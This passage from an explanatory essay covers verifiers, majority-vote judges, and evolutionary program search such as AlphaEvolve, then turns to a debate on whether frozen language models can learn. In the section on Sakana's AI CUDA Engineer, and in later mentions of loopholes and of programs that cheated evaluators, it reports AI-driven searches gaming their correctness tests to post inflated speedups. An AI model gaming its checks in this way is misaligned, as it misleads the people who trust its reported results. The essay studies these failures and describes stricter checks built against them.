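Choosing how many samples to draw can go wrong in the same way as choosing an answer. A developer may measure accuracy at 64 values of n, the number of samples, and adopt the one with the highest result, but that result is partly luck. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, calculated how many answers are needed to guard against this. With 100 questions, 6,400 answers are enough for an unbiased estimate at every value of n up to 64. A standard method needs 192,000 to guarantee with 95% confidence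 that all 64 estimates are within about 3 percentage points of the truth. Their own method needed 79,133 in a new study. One reason so many are needed is that a rare wrong answer with a very high score can decide the result when n is large. They also examined 185 sets of scored answers, and in the median case accuracy was within about 3 points of its best by the tenth sample.

### A search that defeated its own test

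In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to speed up kernels, the small programs that do calculations on graphics chips. Each candidate kernel had to give the same results as the original code, written with the PyTorch library, and was scored on its speed. Sakana claimed its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch.

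A Twitter user then examined some of the kernels and found that they bypassed the check, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). The search had found a flaw in how the evaluation program handled memory, which let kernels avoid the correctness test in a number of cases. Sakana confirmed this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), on the technology site Hackster.

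This was much worse than an ordinary false pass because the search picked the fastest kernel. A kernel that skips most of the calculation can be faster than any kernel that does all of it, so even if only one candidate in 10,000 skips work this way, a search that keeps the fastest of 100,000 will almost certainly keep one of those.

Sakana's researchers returned to the problem that September in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a revised system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the standard benchmark for such programs, and found an average speedup of 3.13 times. But some kernels appeared to be 50 to 120 times as fast because they exploited loopholes in the tasks, and without the affected tasks the average fell to 1.49. In some tasks, for instance, the correct outputs were so small that rounding error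 could exceed them, so a program that calculated almost nothing might still be close enough to pass.

They built a stricter benchmark that runs each kernel from several starting states and on several input sizes, and measures its speed in more than one way. They also had language models screen the candidates for compilation, memory and numerical errors, and only the most promising half went on to the slower test on a real chip. In small trials, the models were right 73% to 82% of the time. Under the stricter tests, the best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch, a real improvement but far smaller than the company had first announced.

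The new tests block the loopholes that people have found, but a larger search or a better model may find others. Evolutionary search also tends to spread whatever it finds. In the revised system, each prompt included up to five earlier kernels that had passed, ordered from slowest to fastest, so an undetected cheat would have appeared last, as the fastest example.

### Asking more judges

One response to an unreliable verifier is to take a majority vote among several. If their errors are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority is wrong less often than a single verifier. For example, if each of nine verifiers has a 30% chance of accepting a wrong answer, the majority accepts it only 10% of the time. But voting increases the error rate when each verifier is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong answer is persuasive enough that each verifier has a 70% chance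 of accepting it, the majority accepts it 90% of the time.

Iyengar measured both effects with eight language models as judges. On a set of 500 MATH problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Using a majority vote of nine judgments instead of a single judgment raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. The rate for wrong answers rose slightly more in proportion, and the final results hardly changed, so the additional judgments wasted computing power. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly increased that of correct ones. With 64 samples per question, voting raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points.

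Weaver, a system that Saad-Falcon and colleagues published in 2025, combines the scores of many weak verifiers into one. According to Iyengar's analysis of their data, choosing the answer with the highest combined score gave 86% to 93% accuracy on the MATH problems, compared with about 81% for selection by the judges. On GPQA it gave only about 43%, worse than asking a single judge. Combining weak verifiers can therefore improve selection in one subject but make it worse in another.

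Since no fixed rule was reliable, Iyengar wrote a planning program that uses a small set of tasks with known answers to estimate how often the models and verifiers err and how far their errors overlap. It then divides the budget between samples and checks. The best version of the planner in each setting came within a percentage point of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. On real software repairs, for example, filtering a single attempt through a model judge reduced the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected good repairs and there was no second attempt. With four or more attempts, a strict filter was worthwhile. For a problem that nobody has solved, there are no known answers, so a searcher must hope that the verifier errs about as often as it does on similar solved problems.

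### Fewer candidates for a better check

An unreliable verifier can still be useful if a better one can check the few candidates that pass. If 34% of the passing samples are correct, an expert who checks them one at a time will find a correct one after about three on average. Without the test, she would have to check about a hundred.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, build on this idea. They want a verifier that almost never discards a valid solution and, within that limit, removes as many invalid ones as it can. In the notation used above, the expert's workload is

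reviews per valid solution = 1 + f(1 − p) / tp

The average number of passing samples someone must review to find a correct one is one divided by the share of passing samples that are correct. If the test passes 2% of incorrect samples, that average is about 3 when 1% of all samples are correct, 21 when 0.1% are, and 201 when 0.01% are.

The OSVerify method relies on the idea that checking one alleged error is easier than judging a whole proof. A model splits the proof into smaller and smaller parts and lists possible errors in each. A second step checks each alleged error separately to determine whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. OSVerify rejects the proof if it finds even one such error.

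They tested this on mathematics problems with known solutions, which they hid from the verifier. On a set of research-level problems, with at most 5% of valid solutions wrongly rejected, repeated voting by one model rejected 36% of the invalid proofs. OSVerify rejected 58% with the same model, and 62% after further training of the step that checks alleged errors. If 1% of the proofs were valid, the expert would have to read about 68 proofs for each valid one with voting, 45 with OSVerify and 40 with the trained version. On another set, of competition problems, training helped much more, raising the rejection rate from 70% to 90%. That training updates the model's weights, so a system whose models all stay frozen could not use it. Adding votes stopped helping after a point, as it had for Iyengar's judges.

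OSVerify also found errors in each of 11 preprints from OpenAI, and it was the verifier in a system that helped settle three open conjectures. Human experts have since confirmed the proofs. So in research mathematics, a fallible verifier can be enough if human experts check the proofs it accepts. This approach is limited by the experts' time, and checking 40 difficult proofs for each success is still a lot of work.

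A second check can also expose cheating. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) applied one to the roughly 30,000 kernels that Sakana had published. For each of 59 problems, the paper reviewed the fastest kernel that had passed Sakana's test. If that kernel gamed the test or simply called PyTorch's own routines, the paper rejected it and reviewed the next fastest. Because this procedure covers only the fastest kernels, it can be much more thorough than the original test.

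A second check adds more if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the original example, 100 correct and 198 wrong samples passed. If a second test also lets 2% of wrong samples through, and its errors are independent of the first test's, only about four of the 198 pass again, and 96% of the remaining samples are correct. If instead 80% of the wrong samples that passed the first test also pass the second, the correct share only rises from 34% to 39%. Two unit-test suites by the same programmer may overlap this much, as may two judges trained on similar text. When the first check is a simulator, running it again will repeat its errors, and the only independent check may be a physical experiment.

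## How does evolutionary program search work, and what has it found?

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is the best-known system that combines evolutionary search with language models. Two frozen models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the slower but more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro, write its candidate programs.

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, which the same laboratory presented in 2023. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from small models. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), FunSearch found better rules for packing items into bins and larger cap sets (sets of points with no three in a line) than mathematicians had known. AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files of hundreds of lines, in any programming language, and needs only thousands of samples.

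### One full cycle

One of AlphaEvolve's test problems was to pack 26 circles, which may differ in size, into a square with sides of length 1, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best packing known beforehand had a sum of 2.634.

A person first writes a starting program and an evaluator, AlphaEvolve's name for the verifier. The starting program can be crude. For example, it might place equal circles in rows of six, so that each has a radius of 1/12 and the radii sum to 2.17. The evaluator runs the program, checks that every circle lies inside the square and that no two overlap, and returns the sum of the radii as the score.

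In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), each cycle begins when the software picks one program from the archive as the parent and a few others as inspiration. It puts these into a prompt with their scores, a description of the problem and any hints or research papers the user has supplied. One of the Gemini models then proposes an edit by quoting the lines to replace and writing new ones. The software applies the edit to the parent, the evaluator scores the resulting program, and the program goes into the archive with its score. Many cycles run at once. A thorough evaluation can take around 100 hours of computing, so AlphaEvolve can try each new program on easy cases first and drop programs that do badly.

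In many of the mathematical problems, the evolving program searches for a packing instead of describing one directly. It starts from the best packing so far and has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on it. It is scored on the best packing it finds. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain that this helps because calling a language model is slow and takes a lot of compute, but a single call can produce a program that tries millions of packings with little compute. As a run goes on, the most successful programs tend to shift from making large improvements to making fine adjustments.

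### Keeping the archive varied

If the software always chose the highest-scoring program as the parent, the whole archive would soon descend from one early success. Suppose one program puts 25 equal circles in a five-by-five grid and fits a tiny one into a gap, for a score of 2.54. Another scatters circles of mixed sizes and scores only 2.4. The grid may leave little room for improvement, while the mixed arrangement might lead to 2.63, but only if the software keeps building on it for long enough.

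AlphaEvolve's archive borrows from two older methods that deal with this. In an island model, several subpopulations evolve separately and exchange programs only occasionally, so a strong early program on one island cannot take over the others. The other method, MAP-Elites, sorts programs by some feature besides their score, such as their length or how many different circle sizes they use. It keeps the best program in each category, so the mixed arrangement would survive as the best of its kind.

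Using several scores or several models can also add variety. Novikov and colleagues found that scoring each program on several measures often improved results on the measure they cared about, perhaps because the prompts then contained a wider range of good programs. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs with only the strongest models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper one.

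### Faster matrix multiplication

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are square grids of 16 numbers, using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The standard method takes 64, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve's method works for complex numbers, which include the square root of −1.

The saving grows with the size of the matrices, because each of the 16 entries can itself be a matrix, and the same method can be used to multiply those entries. Using the method five times in this nested way multiplies 1,024×1,024 matrices with about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. It may still not be faster in practice, since these counts ignore additions and the time a computer spends moving data.

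The search evolved a numerical program that looks for multiplication methods, rather than evolving a method directly. The successful version came after 15 edits to a standard starting program. The evaluator rounded the coefficients to whole or half numbers, so the final method is exact and anyone can check it by multiplying out the formulas.

The claim of a first improvement in 56 years needs some qualification. Novikov and colleagues note that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they do not work recursively on larger matrices. An earlier AI system had found a method with 47, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve's method would not save work on matrices of real numbers, because it uses complex multiplications, each of which takes at least three real ones.

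*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) removed that last restriction in June 2025. It transformed the complex method into one that uses only fractions and still takes 48 multiplications. The new method works in every number system except those where 1 + 1 = 0. In March 2026, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presented a version with better numerical accuracy. So people improved the result within a year, but they started from AlphaEvolve's discovery.

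AlphaEvolve also beat the best known methods for 13 other matrix sizes. For 3×3 matrices it only matched the 23 multiplications known since 1976.

### Open problems in mathematics

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the improvements are small, such as raising the sum of the radii in the circle problem from 2.634 to 2.6358. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 spheres so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record.

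Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, extended the list to 67 problems and reported failures as well as successes. AlphaEvolve again matched the best known result on most problems and improved several. Setting up a problem took at most a few hours on average.

The evaluator could confirm individual constructions, but some results needed a proof that the construction works in general. One problem is to find the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction, in a geometry with finitely many points. AlphaEvolve found a new construction in three dimensions, and a second AI system, Deep Think, derived a proof and a formula for the construction's size. A third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In four and five dimensions the proofs were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians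 checked them by hand.

Human knowledge made a large difference. On a related problem, AlphaEvolve at first found only sets much larger than the best known. When the mathematicians told it that smaller ones existed, without describing them, it soon found much smaller sets and eventually came close to the known result. Experts on a problem also got much better results than non-experts. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve does well when the answer is an undiscovered combination of standard ideas, but is probably the wrong tool when a problem needs a deep new insight.

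### Complexity theory

In September 2025, Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan reported results in *AI as a research partner* on how hard certain problems are for any computer. One of these problems, MAX-4-CUT, is to sort the nodes of a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between different groups. Nobody expects to find an efficient method that always gives the best answer, so researchers ask how close to it an efficient method can be guaranteed to get. Earlier work had shown that guaranteeing 98.83% of the optimum is as hard as solving a large family of famously difficult problems. AlphaEvolve helped lower that figure to 98.7%.

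The proof depends on a gadget, a small network that translates pieces of a problem known to be hard into pieces of MAX-4-CUT. Putting a better gadget into the existing proof gives a stronger theorem about networks of every size. AlphaEvolve's gadget has 19 nodes, and some of its links have up to 1,429 times the weight of others. In a second project, AlphaEvolve found networks with up to 163 nodes that help show how hard a similar problem is on random networks. Earlier computer searches had stopped at 10 nodes.

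Checking a gadget by brute force is slow. AlphaEvolve wrote a checking program that ran about 10,000 times as fast, which let the search try far more gadgets. The researchers then checked the final gadgets with the original brute-force program, so an error in the fast version could have wasted effort but not produced a false theorem.

### Google's own computers

Novikov and colleagues also report four uses inside Google.

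| Use | Reported gain | How Google checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity | Simulator, recent workloads kept out of the search, then measurements after deployment |
| A program that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training | 23% faster on average, cutting total training time by 1% | Timing on real chips, with half of the input sizes kept out of the search |
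| An arithmetic circuit in an AI chip | Fewer unnecessary bits | Review by chip designers |
| A program that runs a model's attention calculations | 32% faster | Random tests during the search, then review by human experts |

The circuit improvement is less impressive because Google's ordinary design software also found it independently. The gain in Gemini's training is notable because the search used frozen Gemini models to speed up the training of future ones. Novikov and colleagues call such gains moderate and say this kind of feedback takes months.

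A later update, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), claims many more uses. According to the company, AlphaEvolve took two days to improve the rules for what a computer keeps in its fast memory, work that had taken people months. It reportedly also made FM Logistic's routes 10.4% more efficient and reduced a DNA sequencing system's errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. These figures come from Google and its partners, without an outside check. The update lists only successes, so it doesn't show how often the method fails.

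### The model, the archive or the number of trials?

Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve matter by removing or restricting one at a time and repeating the search on two problems, matrix multiplication and touching spheres. One version gave the model the same starting program every time, so it could not build on earlier attempts. Another left background information out of the prompt. On matrix multiplication, they also tried a single small model and a version that evolved only one part of the program. Every change made the results clearly worse. This suggests that both the archive of earlier attempts and the model matter, but the evidence covers only two problems, with three runs of each version.

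Georgiev and colleagues found that extra trials can make up for a weaker model on some problems but not on others. They compared a strong model with one that cost about a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token. On a fairly easy problem in analysis, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but still beat the published record for much less money, a few dollars in total. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions.

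### Is plain sampling as good?

In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov and colleagues argue that evolution gets much better results from a model than repeated sampling does. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this kind of claim with two simple methods. The first is best-of-n, which samples up to 2,000 independent programs and keeps the best. The second works in rounds and adds three earlier programs, with their scores, to each prompt. It picks these at random from the programs that ran successfully, so it has a small memory but doesn't favour good programs.

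AlphaEvolve is not public, so the paper compares these methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI that works on similar principles. Every method had a budget of $20 per problem and used the same prompts. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and the method with rounds did so on six. The table shows five of the nine.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Random earlier programs in the prompt |
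|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

AlphaEvolve's results are not directly comparable, because it probably had a much larger budget and more advice from experts. Its lead on the touching spheres is very large, but the experiment cannot show how much of that lead came from evolution.

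How people set up a problem sometimes mattered more than the search method. On the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve had lowered the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, and all three methods they ran then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. The prompt also mattered. ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs with expert hints, but in only one of three without them.

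In another test, each method was limited to 50 programs per problem on ten difficult optimisation problems, and both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine learning competitions, independent sampling matched or beat a specialised evolutionary system in only two, while the method with earlier programs in the prompt did so in six.

One weakness of the mathematical comparison is that Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) show in *Evolution or Illusion?* that single runs can be misleading. They ran three evolutionary systems 40 times each on five tasks. On the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points so that the smallest triangle between any three is as large as possible, AdaEvolve had the best average result from a single run, but EvoX came first when they kept the best of 40 runs. A ranking based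 on one run may therefore not hold when people run each system many times and keep the best result.

The same researchers then compared these systems with independent sampling in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026). Researchers usually give both methods the same number of candidate programs. But an evolutionary prompt includes earlier programs, and each new candidate uses about six times as many tokens as an independent sample. When the researchers gave both methods the same number of tokens and excluded programs that cheated the evaluator, evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons and by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem.

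Counting tokens reduced evolution's average lead only from 9% to 7%, despite the sixfold difference in token use. Independent sampling had nearly stopped improving by then, so the additional samples added little. The last doubling raised its best score by between 0% and 3.6%, depending on the task. Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, so Oved and colleagues describe their margins as lower bounds, which is the best argument for evolution in these results.

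A 5% lead can also be large. Two of the three evolutionary systems were 4% ahead on circle packing, whereas AlphaEvolve's new record on that problem was less than 0.1% above the old one. A 4% difference would matter to someone trying to set a record, but perhaps not to someone who only needs a good packing. Oved and colleagues suggest that evolution has a large advantage on problems like Heilbronn because edits to a good program keep improving it for a long time. On their other four tasks, a fresh attempt does almost as well for much less money.

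Simple sampling also lets someone with thousands of copies of a model use them all at the same time, whereas evolutionary search has to wait for the results of one round before it can build on them. In experiments by Gideoni and colleagues, ShinkaEvolve took about 10 hours per problem, while the simple methods took one to three hours.

### The need for an automatic evaluator

All of these methods need an evaluator that works without human help. Novikov and colleagues call this AlphaEvolve's main limitation. It rules out tasks that require manual experiments, and they note that only some experiments in the natural sciences can be simulated or automated. AlphaEvolve can also use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as a program's simplicity, but its developers have not optimised it to rely on these grades.

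Evolution works best if the score also rewards partial progress. In one problem studied by Georgiev and colleagues, the goal is to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. The number of touching pairs doesn't change when two cylinders move closer together without meeting. They instead used a score based on the distances between the cylinders, and the search became faster and more successful. If an evaluator can report only success or failure, every program in the archive has the same score until one succeeds, so selection can't favor the programs that are closer to succeeding.

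## Can a system of frozen models learn as a whole?

After a successful run, AlphaEvolve's archive holds better programs than it started with, although the weights of the models that wrote them have not changed. The models have not learned in the narrow sense, but perhaps the whole system of models, verifier and archive has learned.

### Learning as selection

The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in 1960 that people gain knowledge in much this way. In his theory of blind variation and selective retention, a thinker produces many ideas without knowing which will work, tests them, and keeps the ones that do. The book *Without Miracles* quotes his claim that this process is fundamental to "all genuine increases in knowledge". If he was right, learning is itself a kind of search, rather than a separate process that search might replace.

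A language model's attempts are far from random, but Campbell's theory does not require them to be. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, makes this point and admits that his own earlier work wrongly equated "blind" with "random". Campbell gave examples of blind variation but never defined it precisely. Simonton fills the gap by defining its opposite, sightedness:

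s = p × u × v

Here p is the initial probability of producing the idea, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how well the thinker knew this beforehand. Each runs from 0 to 1. A programmer who immediately thinks of a perfect fix and is certain that it will work has s = 1. If she had only a 10% chance of thinking of it and only an educated guess that it would work (v = 0.5), s would be 0.05. Large searches are meant for problems where s is close to 0.

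*The Principle of Blind Variation* argues that guided guesses rely on knowledge gained through earlier trial and error. People did much of the trial and error behind a language model's guesses, and the model learned the results from their writing.

Gabora (2013) objects that creative work does not fit this pattern. When Picasso sketched for *Guernica*, each sketch affected how he judged the next, so the sketches were not competing under a single standard. AlphaEvolve's candidates usually are, because the evaluator scores them all by the same rule. But people chose that rule, and they sometimes have to change it, as the mathematicians did when counting touching cylinders proved a poor guide. A system that cannot revise its own scoring rule depends on people for that part of learning.

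### Selection and Bayes' rule

Selection has the same mathematical form as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence. Suppose an archive holds 100 programs, of which 60 use approach A, 30 use B and 10 use C. In each round, the software copies every program in proportion to its fitness, which is 1 for A, 2 for B and 4 for C, and then scales the total back to 100. It makes no edits. The first round produces 60 copies of A, 60 of B and 40 of C, so their shares become 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%. This is the discrete replicator equation, a basic model of natural selection:

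xᵢ′ = xᵢwᵢ / w̄

where xᵢ is the share of variant i, xᵢ′ is its share one round later, wᵢ is its fitness and w̄ is the average fitness of the population.

| Rounds | A | B | C | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 18% | 35% | 47% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 6% | 26% | 68% | 3.3 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 9% | 91% | 3.8 |

Now suppose an engineer thinks there is a 60% chance that a fault is in part A of a machine, a 30% chance that it is in B and a 10% chance that it is in C. She runs a test and gets a result that has a 20% probability if the fault is in A, 40% if it is in B and 80% if it is in C. Bayes' rule multiplies her earlier probability for each hypothesis H by the probability of the evidence E under that hypothesis, and divides by the overall probability of the evidence, here 32%:

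P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

Her new probabilities are 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%, the same as the programs' shares after one round. If she repeats the test and gets the same result each time, her probabilities will match the rest of the table. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, discovered this match independently. A variant's share corresponds to the probability of a hypothesis, its fitness to the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, and average fitness to the overall probability of the evidence.

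The match does not prove that selection is learning. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) points out that many systems follow the same equation without inferring anything. If someone has three savings accounts with different interest rates, each account's share of the total changes by this equation, but nobody would say the money is learning. Selection also differs from the engineer's inference because a program's fitness depends on what the verifier rewards, while the engineer's evidence depends on where the fault is. A kernel that passes its test by cheating therefore gains share just as a true hypothesis gains probability.

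### Where new variants come from

Neither equation can produce anything new, because a variant with zero share or a hypothesis with zero probability stays at zero, however good it is. Shalizi describes Bayesian updating as natural selection "without variation". An approach D with a fitness of 8 would never appear in the table's population through selection alone. But if 1% of the copies of C came out as D in each round, D would have a share of 0.25% after one round and about 92% after ten.

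With mutation added, Bayes' rule alone no longer describes the process. Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, shows that it corresponds to a step in a hidden Markov model, which is used to track something that changes and can't be seen directly, such as an aircraft known only from noisy radar readings. He suggests that evolution is therefore more like tracking than learning, since such trackers tend to forget old observations exponentially fast. A search system can avoid some of this forgetting by keeping old programs in its archive, so that a program from the first round can still become a parent in the hundredth.

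Iacovacci separates what selection contributes from what mutation contributes. If each variant's fitness stays constant, average fitness changes in one round by

Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄ + E[wτ]/w̄

Var(w) is the variance of fitness in the population. For each variant, τ is the average change in fitness that mutation causes in its copies, and E[wτ] is the population average of fitness multiplied by τ. In the example, selection raises average fitness by 0.525 in the first round, and turning 1% of C's copies into D adds another 0.01. But selection adds nothing once all the programs are equally fit, and from then on only new edits can raise average fitness.

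In a program search, the frozen model writes those edits. Its weights and the prompt determine how often an edit helps and which variants are likely to appear. The equation assumes a very large population, so it only roughly describes a real archive, but it shows why good selection cannot make up for a model that never produces a useful edit.

### Where the system stores what it learns

As with the median function, a system that loses its archive returns to its initial state. If the model is replaced with a fresh copy and the archive is kept, the system loses nothing, so what it learned is in the archive, not in the weights.

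*Continual Learning in Transition* describes several places outside the weights where an agent can accumulate abilities. It can keep a memory that lasts across sessions, a library of reusable programs it has written, and rules of behaviour that it refines after feedback. After the work on the median function, for example, the memory might contain a note about empty lists, the library might contain the finished function, and the rules might include running the tests before submitting.

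A model has to understand a note to benefit from it, but it can use a tool without being able to explain how the tool works. For example, a model that cannot derive a statistical formula can still call a program that calculates it, as long as it knows when to do so. Tools can also speed up the search, as AlphaEvolve's fast checking program did for MAX-4-CUT. With tools, a system can therefore gain abilities that no copy of its model has alone.

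### Byrnes's argument that frozen models cannot really learn

In March 2026 Steven Byrnes argued that this kind of storage is no substitute for what he calls real continual learning. In his account, learning stores information and also builds new concepts on earlier ones. He argues that if a 15-year-old becomes a world expert in some field by 35, no system of notes could have given the teenager the same abilities without those 20 years of learning. He also expects that a group of brilliant people sealed off from the world for a hundred years would develop entirely new sciences, and he does not think that frozen language models could do the same.

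His next premise is that a frozen model has to interpret any unfamiliar ideas in a text again for every token it produces, because its weights don't change. It chooses each token with a forward pass, which runs the text through a fixed stack of layers, each building on the results of the one below.

Some ideas also have to be understood in order. An eigenvector, for example, is a direction that a matrix (a grid of numbers) stretches or shrinks without turning, so understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding how a matrix acts on a direction. Byrnes argues that if a chain of new ideas is longer than the model's layers can process in one pass, the model cannot use the last idea when producing its next token.

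Byrnes argues that if a model writes down what it has worked out so far, its notes are just more text, like extra textbook pages, and it must also make sense of them within one pass. A person's brain changes as she studies, so she can understand next month what she could not understand today. He thinks that sending her finished notes back in time to herself would not help much, because her earlier self would still need weeks to learn the subject.

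Byrnes concludes that a frozen model could not learn a field wholly outside its training from a textbook in its context window. He imagines a model trained on data that excludes linear algebra and everything that depends on it. The model is then given one or more linear algebra textbooks and has to answer difficult questions that go beyond them. Byrnes strongly predicts that it would fail, but he says nobody has run the experiment.

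Byrnes also rejects the idea that a model could learn how to learn by studying examples of learning. He imagines a network that learns an Atari game over a million rounds of practice, while a language-model-style network trains to imitate it and is then frozen. He expects the imitator to copy the play it has seen but not to keep improving beyond it, because the original improved through a vast number of weight updates. In the discussion, one critic offered a published experiment as a counterexample but later conceded that its graph did not show the imitator beating the best play in its training data.

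Byrnes's claim is about the variation available for selection. If a solution needs a concept the model lacks, notes in the archive will do little to make that solution appear among the samples.

### Replies to Byrnes

Critics in the same discussion replied that written reasoning removes the limit on the number of steps. A network with 100 layers can take only about 100 sequential steps in one pass, but each token it writes is fed back into the first layer, so the next pass can build on the results of the last. After 1,000 tokens, the computation can be up to 100,000 steps deep. A model might use the first few hundred tokens to work out a simple description of a matrix, then rely on that description when working on eigenvectors.

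Byrnes answers that the description is still text that the model must understand in one pass. The critic thinks some explanations might be good enough for this. Reinforcement learning, training that rewards success, could teach a model to write explanations suited to how it reads, and to try another when one fails. The model would be frozen while it studied the new field, but it would already know how to take useful notes.

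Another reply is that stored activations can act somewhat like changed weights. Activations are the intermediate results the network calculates as it reads. The software stores some of them at every layer, and the network uses them to process later tokens. If the stored activations include a good representation of "matrix", they change how the model handles the word from then on, much as a weight update would.

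Both sides accept that this has a limit. A layer can use stored results from its own level but not from higher ones, so the deepest results can reach the lower layers only through the tokens that the model writes. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, far less than the thousands of numbers in the activations behind it. The critic agreed that current models are bad at learning this way and claimed only that continued scaling could plausibly fix this.

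The most important reply for assessing danger is that many tasks require few new concepts. The same critic argued that AI research may be such a task, because the relevant fields are well developed and many improvements are still easy to make. Byrnes accepts part of this. He thinks that someone who had read two billion lines of code could, without learning anything new, do programming tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, by recombining familiar ideas.

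A defender of Campbell's view could also answer that selection can keep a solution nobody understands, as natural selection produced eyes long before anyone understood optics. *The trial-and-error method* argues more generally that selection works whether or not foreknowledge guides the trials. A model with a poor grasp of a new field might still make an edit that happens to help, and the verifier would keep it. Search would then need more trials but could still succeed, and a quick test may make the extra trials practical.

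### Which premises can experiments settle?

Whether learning must build new concepts to count as "real" is partly a matter of definition, and no experiment can settle it. The network's design limits how many steps it can take in one pass, and the critics do not dispute this. A different design could relax this limit, for instance by feeding the top layer's results directly back to the bottom.

The main empirical disagreement is over whether any text could explain a new field well enough for a frozen model to use it. Byrnes's indirect evidence is that companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, that models struggle with large and unusual private codebases, and that some researchers doing very original work find that models fall back on familiar ideas. This evidence fits his view, but it also fits the weaker claim that models of early 2026 handled long and complicated contexts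 badly, a problem that would be easier to fix.

The memory experiments in *Learning on the Job* do not settle the question either, because they did not test whether a frozen model could acquire a whole new system of concepts from stored text.

The linear algebra experiment would be a more direct test, but the result could be hard to interpret. Removing everything that depends on linear algebra would also remove much of modern physics, statistics and computing, so the model might fail because it was worse at mathematics in general. A fair test would need a comparison with a second model that had lost a similar amount of other technical material. An easier option would be to test a model on an invented formal system in which each definition depends on the one before. If Byrnes is right, accuracy should collapse once the chain of definitions is long enough, however much the model writes, whereas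 his critics would expect more written reasoning to restore it.

Whether a dangerous task needs new concepts is also an empirical question, and the answer will differ between tasks. Byrnes's argument is no reassurance about a task that needs only a rare combination of known techniques.

### Getting better at one problem and getting better at the next

A system can improve on one problem without becoming better at the next. Suppose someone tries all thousand settings of a combination lock and finds that 742 opens it. She can now open that lock immediately, but this doesn't help her open a lock with a different combination. If she also notices that each dial on this brand of lock clicks at the right digit, she can open any lock of that brand in at most 30 tries, ten for each dial.

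*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as requiring a system to keep improving throughout its existence. Finding 742 does not meet that definition, but noticing the click is a step towards it. *Continual Learning in Transition* similarly notes that sampling and search can improve the answer to one query but usually leave the system unchanged afterwards. Even if the software saves the answer, that answer may be only the equivalent of 742.

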